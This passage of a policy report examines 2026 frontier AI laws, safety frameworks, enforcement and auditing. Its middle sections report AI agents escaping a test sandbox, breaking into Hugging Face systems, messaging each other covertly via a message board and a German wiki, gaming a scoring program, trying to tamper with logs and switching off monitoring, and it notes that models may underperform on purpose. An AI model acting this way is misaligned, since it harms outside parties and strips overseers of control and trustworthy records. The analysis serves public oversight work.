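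OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous about this and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

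The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said the model had shown no long-range autonomy, but it has no definitive test for this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. There is some tension in OpenAI's position, because it assumed the worst on cybersecurity when it could not be sure, but accepted indirect evidence on autonomy, which it could not measure directly either.

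Even if the Midas Project reads the Preparedness Framework correctly, California would have to show that OpenAI was legally bound to follow it. OpenAI now treats the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the binding document. A prosecutor could still argue that the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids separately. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and ambiguous wording makes it easier for a company to claim good faith.

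The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the break-in at the software company Hugging Face in July. The office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

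Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that an SB 53 violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary. Anthropic changed its plan the same month.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

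The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. This has some force, since one laboratory's pause does not remove the danger if another trains the same model six months later. But a promise that lapses under competition fails in the circumstances it was written for. Later in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The institute noted that neither had offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

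SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days, and no official has to accept the justification. Even this duty probably did not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, since Anthropic had declared two months earlier that its legal framework was a separate document. In the same December statement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", including when competition intensifies.

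Anthropic openly dropped the pause pledge and explained at length why it had loosened promises to act alone. Many smaller changes got less attention. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the policy one commitment at a time and found 86 material changes, such as changes to what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds. Of these, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 from Anthropic's own account of the revision alone. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of the policy's seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

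### Can readers see a framework change?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and observed that, without a list of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed up this remark by collecting every version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. In eight revisions that came with some account from the company of what had changed, he counted 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of them. For about half of those, the company mentioned the type of commitment that changed but not how it changed. The rest, 30% of all the changes, were not mentioned at all.

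Companies were also quieter about bad news. They left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, against 52% of strengthened ones.

The figures provide no evidence that SB 53 led companies to identify more of their changes. Companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions completed before 1 January 2026 and 67% in the five completed after it. The two groups consist mostly of different companies, so the increase is weak evidence of the law's effect. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

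These results depend on judgement. Zhu designed the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. He used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the initial sorting and for all the independent checks, and no other person classified the changes. Agreement in the checks was good on whether a change was material, but weaker on whether the company had announced it.

xAI presents a simpler case. It revised its framework in June 2026, with 44 material changes, 24 of them for the worse, and published no account of the revision at all. If xAI's revenue is high enough to make it a large developer under SB 53, that is hard to square with the duty to give a justification. The statute does not define a material modification, which leaves xAI some room to argue, though 44 changes would be a lot to call immaterial.

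Changes to the legal frameworks can also be hard to follow. Anthropic listed its changes across four versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but it removed the three older versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against them there. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say in which direction it went. This would take little work, because a copy with the changes marked would be enough.

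### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, three weeks after SB 53. Like California, South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Operators of systems above that threshold may have to draw up a risk-management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report on what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Officials called the Act a world first, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). It was a first only among individual countries, since the EU's duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025.

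South Korea's AI Act now binds companies, but they face no penalty yet for ignoring it. The government granted a grace period of at least a year for both fines and fact-finding investigations (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Delaying fines is reasonable because it gives companies time to learn unfamiliar rules, but delaying investigations means the government will learn less during that time about whether companies comply. According to Park (2026), fines will be at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, once they begin.

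### What a breach would cost

Take a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day:

| Law | Highest fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 0.00004% | 13 seconds |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
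| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to finish certain tests before a release, but skips them to launch a week early. If the new model raises that week's revenue by 1%, the company gains about $9.6 million. It would keep $8.6 million of that even after paying SB 53's highest fine for one violation. California would have to prove about ten violations to cancel the gain. In Europe, a less than 1% chance of paying the highest fine would be enough to make the expected fine larger than the gain.

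The leading companies can afford more than their revenue alone would allow. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with that much funding could treat SB 53's fines as a minor business expense.

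### What the fines leave out

A court order restricting a developer's work on frontier models, even for a month, could hurt it more than any fine in the American statutes. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's November suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. Neither court has issued such an order so far. OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

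Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose information. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about security incidents. In litigation, the state can ask a judge to compel answers and documents. Some of these may become public, whereas the incident reports that developers file under SB 53 stay confidential.

The suit also shows that keeping two documents is of limited use. Bonta accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A deception claim under consumer law does not depend on whether the company made the promise in an official SB 53 framework, so an ambitious voluntary policy can still create legal risk. A company's lawyers may respond by making the voluntary policy vaguer too.

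Damage to reputation is harder to measure. The Midas Project's complaint reached the national press within a week and drew a detailed public answer from OpenAI, which no fine had yet done. For a company that sells to banks and hospitals, a reputation for breaking safety promises might matter more than a $1 million fine. But the Future of Life Institute criticised four companies for retreating on pause pledges, so it is difficult for a customer to punish any one of them by going elsewhere.

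### New duties and old habits

Developers had already been doing most of what they did in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces voluntary safety frameworks back to 2023 and notes that several companies added sections on misalignment and self-replicating AI in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years, and that the law formalised what responsible laboratories already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly concludes that, across the states in general, the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

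Some of the developers' conduct does result from SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote compliance frameworks for the act, and OpenAI took its thresholds for deaths and damage and its list of crimes from it. Both companies now promise to publish and justify material changes to those frameworks, as the act requires. A company would also now break the law by dropping its framework altogether, and this may prove the most valuable change if commercial pressure grows.

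Meta is the hardest case to classify. Its 2026 revision added 57 commitments, far more than any other company's in Zhu's study, and its grade for safety frameworks improved. Meta had published a framework before any law required one, so it might have expanded the framework anyway. It also faced European enforcement from August 2026 and could not rely on the Code of Practice, which it had refused to sign. SB 53 may have contributed, but a possible European fine gave Meta a much stronger financial reason to add commitments.

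## July to September 2026: AI agents break into outside systems, and what the laws reached

In the first half of 2026, the new laws mostly produced documents. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody had told these agents to attack the company, and nobody was hurt. The break-in was close to what lawmakers had meant by loss of control, but most of their definitions of a reportable incident require an injury, a very large loss or a model already on the market.

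### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the attack, was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents began to reach the public internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test questions. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details left exposed online to break into part of Hugging Face's live systems and copy four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded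 events.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, began containing the agents, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In May, agents in training runs left messages for one another on an internal system and reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of this. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to one of the cyber tests, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal system. Staff took the system offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were online again a day later.

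METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined how the agents reasoned and worked together. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, says about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

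Some experts reject the term "loss of control" for this. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do. She may well be right about the cause, but a statute that refers to losing or evading control need not depend on why the model acted as it did. The agents got past barriers meant to keep them offline, and OpenAI took twelve days to start containing them.

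### Anthropic, a German wiki and Australian government sites

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

More cases at OpenAI emerged over the following months. Outside researchers found that its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki for two months, mostly unnoticed, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI models had also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control,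 and the number of attacks on outsiders may be much smaller.

### Which clauses fit the Hugging Face case?

The table applies each definition to the facts OpenAI and METR have published, on the assumption that both models used enough training compute to fall under the American laws. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Rule | What would make the event reportable | Result for Hugging Face | Room for disagreement |
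|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, model weights | Tampering with weights or their theft, with death or injury | Not reportable | Almost none |
| SB 53, catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reportable | Almost none |
| SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Not reportable | Over the word "control", but the lack of injury decides it |
| SB 53, deception | Deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed for this, with a materially higher catastrophic risk | **Arguably reportable** | Over every element |
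| RAISE Act | Same four kinds of incident | Not in force until 2027; otherwise the same | Over deception |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model on the market | **Arguably reportable** | Over the harm and the model |
| European Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable | Over whether the Code covers this test |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Failed controls or a model acting on its own, with a higher risk of critical harm | Probably reportable, had it become law | Over whether the risk rose |

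SB 53's deception clause is the only provision in force in America that might have covered the event. The first legal question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Getting past a network barrier is not in itself deceptive. Tricking a scoring program comes closer, although OpenAI could reply that the program measured performance and controlled nothing. The attempts to tamper with logs are harder to explain away, because staff use logs to find out what a model has done.

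The clause also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI invited the models to break into software inside a closed environment, but did not design the test to find out whether they would mislead the company, so on a natural reading the exemption does not apply. OpenAI could argue that anyone who switches off safeguards and rewards hacking should expect evasion, but the exemption requires the test to be designed to elicit deception.

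The remaining requirement is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause concerns the risk that the behaviour demonstrates, so it can apply even though the damage at Hugging Face was nowhere near $1 billion. Hundreds of agents attacked a company's live systems without instructions, which is decent evidence that a worse attack could happen. OpenAI's best answer, that it never meant to release the prototype, carries less weight because SB 53 also addresses models used only inside a company.

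So there is a reasonable case that OpenAI owed California a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when it learned where its agents had gone, the report was due on 4 August. If finding the compromised internal system on 5 July counts as the discovery, the report was due on 20 July. Because such reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

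In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget. The request suggests that OpenAI saw a gap in the law in an area where its own models had just caused problems. The proposal concerns monitoring, so it does not settle whether the reporting clause applied.

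A possible breach of OpenAI's safety framework may be easier to investigate than a missing report. An investigator could compare what staff did on 27 June and 5 July with what the framework told them to do. But the framework covers internal models only "in some cases", so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply.

The clause may better fit a later discovery. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. If they did so during ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply.

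### The same question in Europe

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the same harms as the Code of Practice, such as deaths and serious property damage, but not cybersecurity breaches as such. Nobody died, and Hugging Face kept operating. A lawyer could argue that the event still counts because stealing private code seriously harms property, or because exposing users' login details infringes their right to data protection. Both arguments depend on facts about the victims that OpenAI's account does not include.

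The second obstacle is the model's release status. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, an analyst at the Centre for European Policy, treats the model as unreleased and concludes that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that only one of the two models was unreleased. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Küsters about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable. A company that ran the same test with only the unreleased model would have a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

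The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the facts better because it explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Counted from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. Missing it would not by itself have broken the Act, and the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, so a fine for not reporting in July would be doubtful. Failure to report that continued into August would be easier to punish.

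New York's RAISE Act would mainly have changed the reporting deadline. Its 72 hours, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. A shorter deadline helps when a company knows about an incident and hesitates to report it, but it has no effect in a case such as the German wiki until somebody notices what happened.

### Which authorities knew, and when

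Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Commission official said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before going public. OpenAI therefore did so by 21 July, well within the Code's five-day deadline. But these were briefings, and the Act calls for a report that also covers possible remedies.

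The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". By September, OpenAI had still not filed a report about the RubyGems break-in. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, which gives OpenAI a possible defence.

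The inquiries came from several directions:

- **The European Commission** began with general requests to model providers in August and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest whether the Act reaches these events.
- **California's attorney general**, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. Los Angeles Times dates his subpoena to that month, while IBTimes UK puts it in October.
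- **The Senate** inquiry came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **The Federal Trade Commission**, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies, as an official confirmed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident cannot have caused it.

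Bonta's was the first to reach a court. One of the two grounds of his November suit is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers conduct endangering a whole community. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

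The court orders he seeks matter far more than the civil penalties, which are small. In the complaint, he asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could instead count each misleading statement or each affected user as a violation.

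OpenAI's own technical report contains much of what Bonta needs to show that the company had warning. A frank chronology helps other laboratories avoid the same mistakes, but it also helps people suing the company that published it, which may discourage disclosure. Küsters observes that the public's knowledge of the attack depends on what two companies are willing to share, and contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. None of the laws in force created an independent investigator for AI incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

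### The companies stop some of their work

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the newest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

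OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed internet restrictions on the 20th and consulted an outside chatbot. The company ended that run, then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Associated Press linked the suspension to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it would make that judgment itself.

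On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a costlier decision than a two-week pause, because OpenAI earns nothing from a finished model until it releases it.

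### Could anyone have ordered them to stop?

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law, which was not yet in force, gives the state power to halt training or block a release. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September is voluntary.

The Commission was in a stronger position, because from 2 August it could have made OpenAI restrict or withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe if it had shown a breach. It is much less certain that the Commission could have stopped a training run in California, or blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI offered it in Europe. During these months the Commission used only its power to ask for information.

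American judges can order a company to stop dangerous or deceptive conduct under much older laws, but only after somebody sues. Bonta sued after all these pauses had begun. He may also have had influence without suing. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No public order under that agreement preceded the pauses.

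Three legislators behind the new state laws evidently doubted that those laws were enough. On 4 September, Scott Wiener (SB 53), Alex Bores (RAISE) and Daniel Didech (Illinois's law) asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said the pact would not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

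### Did the law influence the pauses anyway?

The companies appear to have acted voluntarily. They chose what to stop and when to restart, and no official had to approve either decision. They also had good reasons to act. A laboratory whose agents take over its internal systems has a security problem regardless of the law, and customers are unlikely to want a model that ignores the limits on its authority.

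However, the risk of a lawsuit can worry a company even without an order. By the time OpenAI paused training in August, Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, the Commission had gained its power to fine, and Bonta's office was following the case. After July, OpenAI could no longer tell a judge that it had not foreseen an escape. Another escape would have looked reckless and could have exposed the company to punitive damages. In its reply to Bonta's suit, OpenAI cited the safeguards it had adopted as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

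The order of events gives some support to this second reading. OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after finding a serious compromise. It stopped work on a larger scale only after the agents had harmed an outsider and the public knew. If private caution had been enough, the long pause would probably have come before that. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the agents' message board was. If so, they may have learned how bad the problem was at about the same time as everyone else.

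Public embarrassment would also explain the timing, and the published record offers no way to distinguish its effect from that of fear of liability. The new safety statutes probably had the least influence. SB 53's fines were small, and OpenAI could plausibly say that the reporting clause did not apply. The Commission could impose far larger fines, and a California judge could order the company to change how it tests models.

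## Mid-2026: Illinois and California turn to outside auditors

On 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents reached the open internet, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Most of it repeats the California and New York laws, but it adds a yearly independent audit. Two California bills had included such an audit, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and late amendments removed the audit from SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require one. In September California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

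### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* binds the same companies as SB 53, but only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, need an audit. Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so most break-ins that hurt nobody will go unreported there too. Developers must report the incidents that do qualify within 72 hours, as in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

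The Illinois act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but need not check whether it told the state about every one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

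The auditor has to write a report containing:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out;
- the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything they published with redactions. They may require the auditor to read these on company premises and take no copies, and may restrict note-taking. The act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test a model or interview staff.

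The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act does not specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest, and it lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted version, and if they request access to the report, the act grants it "with redactions". The officials who enforce the law may therefore not see the most sensitive passages.

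Skipping the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The same maximums apply if it breaks its own framework. An audit report that lists deviations from the framework would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case, though a bad report is not an offence in itself.

### What California set up in September

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulates the auditors, on 9 September. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the state must open a public register by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of AI controls needed for compliance with state law. The rule covers every kind of AI. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for that company in the previous 12 months. An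 earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

Each audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and where evidence or access was missing. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can meet many of these rules by following their own profession's standards. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so some auditors will have finished a full round of audits before California's register has to open.

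SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organisations. California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by January 2028. To earn the title, an auditor will have to show expertise in assessing the risks that AI systems pose. The law expressly says that no developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

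A developer might still pay for an audit if it helped in court. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary of an earlier version, describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits over harm. Under California's enacted law, an auditor's use of a standard identified under the act is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A jury could count the audit in the developer's favour and still find it negligent. An audit could also hurt the developer if it had warned of a fault that the company then ignored. Illinois gives no immunity either, since its act leaves duties under other laws unchanged.

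Dropping the presumption removed the best commercial reason to hire a verifier, but it was probably the right decision, because a developer that could buy protection from lawsuits would look for the verifier most likely to grant it.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework or whether its model is safe enough, and the two checks may give different results. Suppose two companies have frameworks that require them to test whether a model can switch off its monitoring, then have two vice-presidents review the results. The first company's model switches off its monitoring in a third of the trials, and the vice-presidents review the results and approve the model. The second company's model never switches off its monitoring, but nobody reviews the results. An Illinois auditor would have to record a deviation only at the second company,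 even though the first company's model is more dangerous.

Under both the Illinois measure and AB 1405, auditors check whether a company followed its own rules. SB 813 comes closer to assessing safety, but it sets no maximum level of risk for a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of SB 813 that had minimum standards for legal compliance and separate, advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it, but the final law does not include that distinction.

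The questions overlap if a framework sets numerical limits. If a company promises not to deploy a model that disables its monitoring in more than 5% of trials, the auditor has to look at the trials. But Illinois adopted California's loose wording on what a framework must contain, and the prospect of an audit gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

An auditor would need evidence about the model as well as the paperwork to judge the risk of loss of control. METR listed several kinds of evidence in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, including the first three below. The fourth comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

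| Evidence | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether the model could evade control if it tried | A model may do badly on purpose |
| Records of how a model behaves in use | What it has already done | Agents can tamper with logs, as some at OpenAI tried to |
| Trials on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave | Whether the company's tests catch a known fault | A fault that arises by itself may look different |
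| The model's written reasoning | Plans to deceive or escape | The reasoning may leave out what actually drives the model |

In May 2026 METR (2026) showed how an outsider can test a safety claim. It reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A compliance auditor could have stopped after noting that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published the result.

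### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under all three laws, the company being audited picks the auditor and pays the bill. The best evidence on what this does to an audit comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator for two years on 473 plants. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for them:

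1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. For particulates (fine dust and soot), those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

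Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

| Condition in Gujarat | Illinois | California |
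|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No | No |
| Payment from a central fund | No, though the fee can't depend on the result | No, though a verification organisation's fee can't depend on the result |
| Random back-checks | No | No; the state can investigate complaints |

Paying auditors a fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly protects their independence, because an auditor who delivers bad news may not get the contract next year. Illinois could fix this without creating a new tax, since it already charges large developers for the cost of running the law. If the legislature gave it the power, the agency could add the auditors' fees to that charge and choose the auditors itself.

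The comparison with Gujarat has limits. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, and the American laws set no limit, so a back-check might produce only a second opinion. The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a plant that polluted too much, which gave owners a reason to clean up once auditors reported accurately. An Illinois developer faces a fine only if it breaks the act or its own framework. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many plants, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of auditors and developers. The finding about money probably does carry over, since an AI auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client.

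### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

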